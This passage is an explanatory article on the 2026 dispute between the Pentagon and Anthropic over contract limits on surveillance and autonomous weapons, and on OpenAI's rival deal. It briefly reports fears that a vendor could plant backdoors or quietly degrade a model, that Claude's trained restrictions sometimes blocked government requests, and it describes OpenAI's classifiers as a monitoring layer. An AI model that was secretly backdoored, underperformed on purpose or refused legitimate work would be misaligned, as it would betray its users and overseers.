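# The AI Guardrails Act and the Pentagon–Anthropic dispute over limits on military AI

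## The rules on military AI before the dispute

The AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) is a bill to restrict how the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) uses artificial intelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it on 17 March 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had sought its limits by contract rather than legislation, and the limits in Slotkin's bill may not be the same.

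At the start of 2026, the Pentagon's limits on weapons came mostly from a policy it had written for itself. A mixture of constitutional law, statutes and internal procedures governed surveillance, with a wide gap for data that the government buys. Very few rules covered AI models as such. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to build a framework for assessing the models it uses, but Congress gave it until June 2027 to finish and set no performance thresholds, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the gap in saying that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on the models' reliability.

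### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. The revised policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to the whole Department of Defense, including the military services and the combatant commands.

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target, not by how sophisticated their software is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, so long as a person decides which targets to engage. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is therefore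 semi-autonomous, even if the pilot does nothing to guide it after launch.

An operator may also select a discrete group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as one. So a drone that searches a wide area for tanks of a given model and attacks the ones it finds would be autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

People in this debate often talk instead about a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (able to watch and halt the weapon) or "out of the loop" (autonomous). The middle term causes some confusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts on-the-loop weapons with autonomous ones, whereas the directive's glossary counts them as autonomous because the operator does not have to approve an engagement.

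The directive also does not cover cyber tools, unarmed aircraft, mines, or any system that is not a weapon system. It therefore seems to exclude an AI model that helps analysts sift intelligence or helps planners draft an operation. According to the Congressional Research Service, there was no public evidence as of April 2026 that the Pentagon was running Claude or any other leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

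Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice:

- Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check the design and the test plans. For example, the weapon should keep its engagements within the time and area that its commanders intended, and break off or get further input from an operator if it cannot.
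- Before fielding, meaning operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. By now they need evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, as well as adequate training for operators and a completed legal review.

A weapon goes through both reviews again if developers change its algorithms, mission or kinds of target so substantially that its earlier approval no longer covers it.

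The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from these requirements. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous systems that defend a staffed base or vessel against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select equipment and not people as targets. The exemptions also cover similar defenses for drones and other uncrewed craft, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

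It is hard to tell how much the senior review has constrained anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a Pentagon official at a January 2023 briefing declined to comment on individual systems. The department may have built nothing that needed review, or it may have reviewed weapons in secret. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the route to approval clearer without adding major new limits.

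### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive's central standard, the Pentagon will design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each shot.

The Congressional Research Service gives two reasons. First, "appropriate" is a flexible word. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Second, human judgment over the use of force means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require controlling it manually. For example, a commander might study a stretch of desert, conclude that the only vehicles there belong to the enemy, and release a weapon to search for and attack them for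 an hour. The commander has exercised judgment in this sense, even though nobody will look at the individual targets before the weapon strikes them.

American policy allowed autonomous weapons under certain conditions, although a number of news reports had suggested that it prohibited them. Whoever authorizes or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the testing requirements are fairly demanding on paper. But the Pentagon itself decides when a weapon is good enough. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is explicitly a less strict standard than the least possible risk.

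### Why a directive is weaker than a statute

A directive binds the department's staff, but the department's leaders can change it. The deputy secretary of defense alone approved the 2023 text, and a successor could replace it without a vote in Congress. A president can also order a rewrite, as Donald Trump did in June 2026. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the department left undefined.

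By the start of 2026, Congress had required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and waivers under it, to the defense committees. The Pentagon could still change the directive as long as it reported the change. If Congress wrote the same standard into a statute, the Pentagon could not loosen it without a new act of Congress, except where the statute allowed waivers.

One argument for keeping the rules easy to change is that military AI moves quickly, and a detailed statute could go out of date or restrict commanders in ways nobody foresaw. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider codifying all or parts of the directive. To address this concern, they propose that Congress might keep some power to waive the rules, or let a prescriptive law expire after one or two years so that legislators have to review it.

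### Surveillance law and the gap for purchased data

The Pentagon's surveillance was subject to law that the Pentagon had not written. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government generally needs a warrant to carry out a search. It is difficult to determine what counts as a search. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that courts look for a physical intrusion into a protected place or a violation of an expectation of privacy that society recognizes as reasonable. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose that expectation in information they hand to a company, first for bank records and then for dialed phone numbers. Applied strictly today, this "third-party doctrine" would leave a great deal of what a phone records unprotected.

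The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment protected those records, partly because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone and partly because the records allowed near-perfect surveillance of the person carrying it. It called the ruling narrow. In June 2026, after the dispute had begun, the Court extended this reasoning to short stretches of location history in *Chatrie v. United States*. In both cases, the government had compelled a company to hand over the data.

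Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual order for each target. The privacy group EPIC notes that this collection also picks up messages to and from Americans, which the government claims the right to search without a warrant. In 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (part of the Pentagon) had been gathering Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress banned that kind of domestic bulk collection.

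The Pentagon's intelligence agencies also work under Executive Order 12333 and its implementing procedures, which let them collect defense-related foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a critical analysis published by Just Security, describes two further sets of rules from 2024. The first is a policy framework for commercially available data, meaning personal data that anyone can buy from a broker. It provides for extra protection of "sensitive" datasets, such as those with a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, but each agency decides what is substantial and which safeguards to apply. The second is President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, which was still in force at the start of 2026 and also relied almost entirely on agencies to oversee themselves.

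None of this stopped an agency from buying data. Phone apps record a phone's location, and brokers package the records and sell them to customers that include the government. The agencies reason that *Carpenter* applies when the government compels disclosure, not when it buys data. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this view in a January 2021 memo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says*. The agency did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for the "purchase or use of commercially-available data for intelligence purposes", and it added that the Court had not addressed bulk purchases of location data for foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Because this reading covers use as well as purchase, it would allow analysts who have bought a dataset to search it for a particular American without a warrant, including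 with an AI model.

Defenders of this reading add that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in data that is openly for sale. Tokson (2024) disagrees in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, arguing that the Constitution protects much of this data and questioning the common assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to a purchase. According to the law review article *End-Running Warrants*, warrantless purchases violated no existing statute, and no court had yet ruled on whether they were constitutional.

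The Pentagon has acknowledged buying such data but has not revealed how much. According to press reports collected by Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the Director of National Intelligence about the National Security Agency's purchases and asked that each intelligence agency inventory the personal data it had bought about Americans, as a government advisory panel had recommended in January 2022.

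AI makes the gap matter more. Older software mostly linked datasets through shared identifiers such as a name or a phone number, and analysts had to sort the material first. A language model can work from unsorted text and infer things the text does not state, including a person's politics. An analyst could ask it who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest. The answer might well be wrong, but no law in force at the start of 2026 required the analyst to get a warrant first.

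### How a defense bill becomes law

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop federal agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up, and most bills fail in a similar way. A Senate bill normally goes first to a committee, which can amend it, send it to the full Senate or take no action. If the Senate passes it, the House must pass the same text, and the president must then sign it, unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override a veto. Smaller defense bills rarely pass on their own, so their sponsors try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. Basumallik and colleagues describe the NDAA as one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass". The House and the Senate each draft a version, and negotiators then settle on a single text. Congress has used the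 NDAA to bar the government from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment. The act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, including a ban on government use of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. But a provision in a draft may not reach the final act. Supporters of a measure to override state AI laws tried to get it into the 2026 act, and it was dropped shortly before the final vote.

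## Anthropic's two contract limits and the Pentagon's refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude for more than a year before any public dispute over its terms. They began using it in November 2024 through Palantir, a software company that works for the military. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company would help the Pentagon identify uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling, but Claude was reportedly the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

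### What Anthropic already allowed

Anthropic accepted military work, including work that supports combat. All Claude users agree to a usage policy that restricts what they may do with it, but Anthropic relaxed this policy considerably for the Pentagon. By January 2026 the military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, to carry out offensive cyber operations and for some kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also made Claude Gov less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threats. The Pentagon used Claude for simulations and operational planning, and Anthropic cites an NBC News report of 25 February that it would let the military use its models for missile defense.

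Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed off limits. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the court that the Pentagon's terms had always contained "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The words "would have" may mean that the early terms ruled out these uses through more general bans rather than two specific clauses. Anthropic's ordinary policy, for example, forbids customers from designing weapons or surveilling people without their consent.

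Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or block requests that broke the terms. The Pentagon did not seem to mind the limits at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow the department, its contractors and subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. It later asked for the same change everywhere it used Claude. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with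 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, a post that includes a say in approving autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this negotiating position a general rule. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The order covered every AI supplier, so the Pentagon could not easily exempt Anthropic without weakening its position with the others.

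Hegseth told the department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. Anthropic was making nearly the opposite argument about weapons.

An "any lawful use" clause makes the law the only limit on what the Pentagon may do with a model. Existing rules did not fully prohibit autonomous weapons or warrantless searches of purchased data, so the Pentagon could have obeyed the law and still done some of the things Anthropic wanted to rule out.

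### What the two limits covered

Anthropic's clearest public wording of the limits is in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February. Amodei called the two uses "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", and defined the latter as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". In its complaint, Anthropic described the same limits as covering "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight" and surveillance of Americans "en masse".

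The limit on weapons appears to be narrower than the category of autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. For example, a ship's gun might pick out and fire at incoming drones by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. This gun is autonomous under the directive, but it probably would not be "fully" autonomous under Amodei's wording, since the sailor still oversees it. Amodei also called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy".

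The surveillance limit is harder to define. Amodei gave one fairly specific example, which was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically assemble them into detailed pictures of very many people's lives. But he did not say how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". An analyst who looks up one American in a purchased dataset is searching for one person, but the dataset may cover millions. Amodei also supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which can also collect Americans' messages. Someone would have had to decide when these activities become domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had some reason to worry about who that would be.

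### Two limits, two reasons

Amodei defended the weapons limit by writing that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day.

Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for this job. It told the court that a language model draws its responses from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and that it sometimes states false things with confidence. A person reading a chatbot's answer may catch the mistake, but a weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may fire before anyone can intervene.

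Amodei added that nobody could rely on autonomous weapons to show the judgment of trained troops, so they would need oversight and guardrails that did not exist yet. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the weapons more reliable, but said it had not accepted. Both objections could stop applying if the technology and the safeguards improved.

Amodei's main concern about surveillance was rights. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values", and that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Congress wrote the existing rules when an agency could collect far more than its analysts could read. Anthropic also raised a reliability concern, telling the Pentagon that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei would presumably have objected even if the system made no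 mistakes.

The case for each limit would therefore change differently as models improve. A more capable model may be better at telling a bus from a troop carrier, which weakens the case for the weapons limit. It will also be better at piecing together someone's life from purchased records, which strengthens the case for the surveillance limit. New privacy law, but not better engineering, could make the surveillance limit unnecessary.

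### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon said that it wanted to do neither of these things, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military also said humans made the final decisions when it used AI in that conflict. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. The Pentagon mainly objected to a company setting them. It said it would not "let ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

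This argument is serious because voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no similar power over Amodei. If the military accepted limits from every supplier, it would also have to follow different rules for each model it used, and a future supplier might set limits for much worse reasons than Anthropic's. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government in one of the later lawsuits. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company is free to criticize the government and turn down its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

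Anthropic accepted part of this objection. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and Anthropic proposed contract language disclaiming any authority over operations. That does not fully answer the objection, because a usage restriction still takes some lawful choices away from the customer. Anthropic's better reply was that the Pentagon could use another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Hegseth said he had many suppliers to choose from. Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude.

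The Pentagon had a weaker case when it said that mass surveillance was already illegal. Some kinds are, such as the bulk collection of domestic phone records. But officials who believed that the government needs no warrant for data it buys could honestly deny any interest in mass surveillance and still think it lawful to use an AI model to analyze purchased location records of millions of Americans. Amodei had objected to exactly this practice.

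#### Could a vendor's limits interrupt an operation?

The Pentagon also worried about needing Anthropic's approval during operations. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael saw it as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". His concern is understandable, because a commander with minutes to act cannot wait for a supplier to respond. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say over operations beyond the usage limits.

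According to press reports, the military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a sensitive operation gave him "material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). The government's records do not show whether the executive was asking about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the task.

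The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, says the Pentagon made its "all lawful purposes" demand because of Anthropic's inquiry. If the inquiry concerned the Maduro operation, it came too late to have caused the demand, which the Pentagon had made the previous fall. The inquiry more likely hardened a position the Pentagon already held.

Whether Anthropic could have disrupted an operation depends on the timing. The district court accepted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. A sudden shutdown in the middle of a mission is therefore very unlikely.

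A new version that refuses certain tasks is more plausible. Anthropic trains some refusals into Claude, including refusals to help make biological or nuclear weapons. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The incident that the government repeatedly cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Still, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to adopt new models within 30 days of release, so it would keep depending on Anthropic's training choices. The Pentagon's testers might catch a blunt refusal before deployment, but they would find it harder to detect a subtle change in how well Claude did a task.

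### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

By mid-February the dispute had reached the press. A Pentagon source told Axios that the department was close to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and would make the company "pay a price". Michael complained to reporters that a company could not sell AI to the department and then not let it "do Department of War things".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make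 Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other business. Using it in this way would have required the government to treat Claude as essential to national security, while designating Anthropic a supply chain risk required a finding that using Claude endangered national security. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", and the district court later made much the same point. A senior Pentagon official had suggested to NBC News that the department would do both.

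Treating Anthropic as a risk and forcing it to supply its models could be consistent if the trouble lay only in the contract terms. A product may be extremely useful even if its supplier is unreliable, and forcing Anthropic to drop the terms would have removed the risk. This explanation fits less well with the risk the Pentagon later described. Michael wrote of a "hostile party" that might plant hidden biases or backdoors in its models. If the Pentagon truly feared this, compelling Anthropic to keep supplying models would have been a strange remedy, since a resentful supplier has more reason to tamper with its product. Hegseth eventually chose the designation, which left open whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to sell software on terms it had rejected.

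Amodei answered on 26 February, a day before the deadline. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He said the company would prefer to keep serving the Pentagon with the two limits in place, but would help with a smooth handover if the Pentagon decided otherwise.

### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have up to six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said the company's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions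 of the United States military". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Hegseth also wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude to answer customer emails. A government lawyer later conceded in court that the sentence had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

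Michael's four-page memorandum setting out the risk is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that the risk had grown in stages during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for what he saw as an approval role, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. Michael described the first of these, a dispute about contract terms, as "potentially manageable" at the outset. His complaint about Anthropic's public statements became central to the lawsuits.

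Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. He relied on an older law specific to the Pentagon and a 2018 law that covers federal agencies more broadly. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, which gave the Pentagon a stronger case against a company that openly restricts what its model does. Both laws required Hegseth to find that he could not reasonably reduce the risk by less intrusive means. He said he could not, but neither he nor Michael recorded which alternatives they had considered. An obvious alternative was to end the contract and buy from another company.

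Anthropic received the notices on the evening of 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." So the Pentagon was apparently still willing to buy Claude on the right terms a day after finding that its use endangered national security. The designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it applied to customers only where they used Claude "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War".

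The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems as soon as practical and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny, summarizing the appeals court's opinion, dates this order to 6 March, which puts the deadline at 2 September, while the district court gives 5 March. The order also covered defense contractors' work for the Pentagon and required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

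## The terms OpenAI and other developers accepted

On 27 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm. A few hours later he announced that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). The deal would let the military use OpenAI's models on classified networks, and Altman said it protected the same two principles Anthropic had fought over.

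Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asked how the Pentagon could suddenly accept the same restrictions it had just punished Anthropic for insisting on. Much of the answer is that OpenAI's restrictions were worded differently. Their first version mostly referred back to existing law and the Pentagon's own policies.

### The published wording

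OpenAI published extracts from the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. The contract language is more qualified than this list, and starts by letting the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes".

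The contract says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites Directive 3000.09 as requiring the Pentagon to rigorously test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deploying it.

On surveillance, the original text says intelligence work involving private information will comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other named authorities. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but qualifies this with "as consistent with these authorities". It also bars domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it. The laws that apply include the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military to enforce the law at home.

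### Limits that move with the law

Suppose the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI model to direct drones that search an area for enemy tanks and attack them without a person approving each attack. To block this under the contract, OpenAI would have to find a law, regulation or policy that requires human control of such a weapon. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, but its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can allow such a weapon. If senior officials had approved the weapon, OpenAI's clause would probably not stop the Pentagon. Anthropic's limit would have blocked this use because it did not depend on the directive.

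The Pentagon can also change the limit after both sides have signed, by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI's clause would immediately become stricter if the Pentagon required a person to approve every strike, or looser if it dropped its existing standard. The Pentagon has less power over surveillance law, much of which comes from Congress and the courts, but the executive branch writes its own orders and directives and is usually the first to interpret the statutes. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment.

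OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that later changes therefore cannot loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which arguably fixes that version. But the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the years attached to the surveillance statutes only identify the statutes. An unpublished clause may settle the question, which became practical in June, when President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. Even if OpenAI is right, freezing the rules would only protect against looser ones, and would not add any limit that the law lacked in February.

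Tying a contract to the law has some value. If the Pentagon used the model illegally, it would also be breaking the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement, though it would first have to find out about the illegal use.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI relies on its own safeguards as well as the agreement's wording. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the protections it runs around its models, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. It also says the Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, and that OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". On this basis, OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

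This could be an advantage. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, whereas OpenAI expects to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. But OpenAI still has to decide what the classifier should block. If it blocks only what the contract forbids, the classifier will have the same gaps as the contract. If it also blocks lawful requests, OpenAI will be exercising much the same control over military users that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic.

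The Pentagon seems to have anticipated this conflict. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that contract papers released in September include a clause seeking a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the clause after the company rejected it, so even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had asked for a model that would seldom refuse.

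OpenAI relies mainly on the cloud-only design to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. The company argues that such a weapon would need a model running on "edge" hardware, such as a computer inside a drone, which the agreement does not cover. The design does prevent the model from being installed in a drone, but it does not obviously rule out a model in a data center that selects targets and sends them to weapons that attack without further approval.

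OpenAI may also have given up little in the weapons clause. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak welcomed the clause but doubted that anyone would realistically have run a killer drone on a large cloud-based model, which he called an extremely poor fit for the job.

### The amendment on purchased data

The first version of the surveillance clause covered "private information", which would have left location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers "up for grabs", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan conceded that the company could not stop an agency from buying commercial datasets, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. She said the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance, but did not respond when Transformer asked her where, and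 Barak could not point to a clause either.

After a public backlash, Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the deal. OpenAI published new language on 2 March, though the two sides had not yet signed it. The amendment says that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

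On its face, the amendment is a considerable improvement. It applies to data the government believes it can lawfully buy and search without a warrant, so it may forbid something the law allows. It also omits the word "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American would seem to violate it, while Anthropic's limit might not have covered that.

How much the amendment adds depends on how a few words are interpreted. "Consistent with applicable laws" might mean that the ban fits the law, or that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears the second reading because the government has long interpreted the law as allowing large-scale surveillance. The group also objects to "intentionally", "deliberate" and the earlier "unconstrained", calling such terms "weasel words". It says the government has for years described its surveillance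 of Americans as incidental to watching foreigners. On that reasoning, an agency could gather many Americans' messages without intentionally surveilling any of them.

Purchased data raises the same problem. Laperruque gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data US Special Operations Command bought. If only 1% of those users were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. Special Operations Command is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion of intelligence agencies would not obviously keep it from using OpenAI's models on such data. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful, but asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a search on its behalf.

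The objection is weaker when an analyst searches a purchased dataset for a named American. Most people would call that deliberate, and the amendment expressly covers the "use" of purchased data. But the government has long argued that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching what it already holds. OpenAI has not indicated that the contract defines "tracking" or "monitoring". Whether an analyst would break the contract by asking the model which people in a dataset are likely to attend a protest may therefore depend on who interprets it.

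Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, made a similar complaint in letters to Hegseth and Altman on 23 March, six days after Slotkin introduced her bill. She quoted Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts expert, as saying the government could "drive a truck through" the surveillance terms. Warren also cited a report in The Atlantic that the talks with Anthropic had faltered because the Pentagon wanted to analyze bulk commercial data on Americans. If that is right, it is surprising that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's amendment days later. Perhaps it thought that "deliberate" left enough room for such analysis, or that it was giving up little because the intelligence agencies were already excluded. A Pentagon official gave Axios a simpler explanation, saying the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

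### Kalinowski's resignation

Altman admitted to employees that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in early March over similar concerns about haste. She wrote that surveillance of Americans "without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

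Kalinowski supported a role for AI in national security and said she respected Altman, but she objected that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its guardrails well enough. OpenAI responded that the deal offered "a workable path" and made its red lines clear. It also corrected reports that she had led all of its robotics work, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) noted. She was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division.

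Her resignation is better evidence of how OpenAI made the decision than of what the contract permits. Still, the two limits she named are stricter than the published terms. The weapons clause does not generally require a person to authorize an attack, and neither version of the surveillance clause requires a judge's approval where the law does not already.

### What remains unpublished

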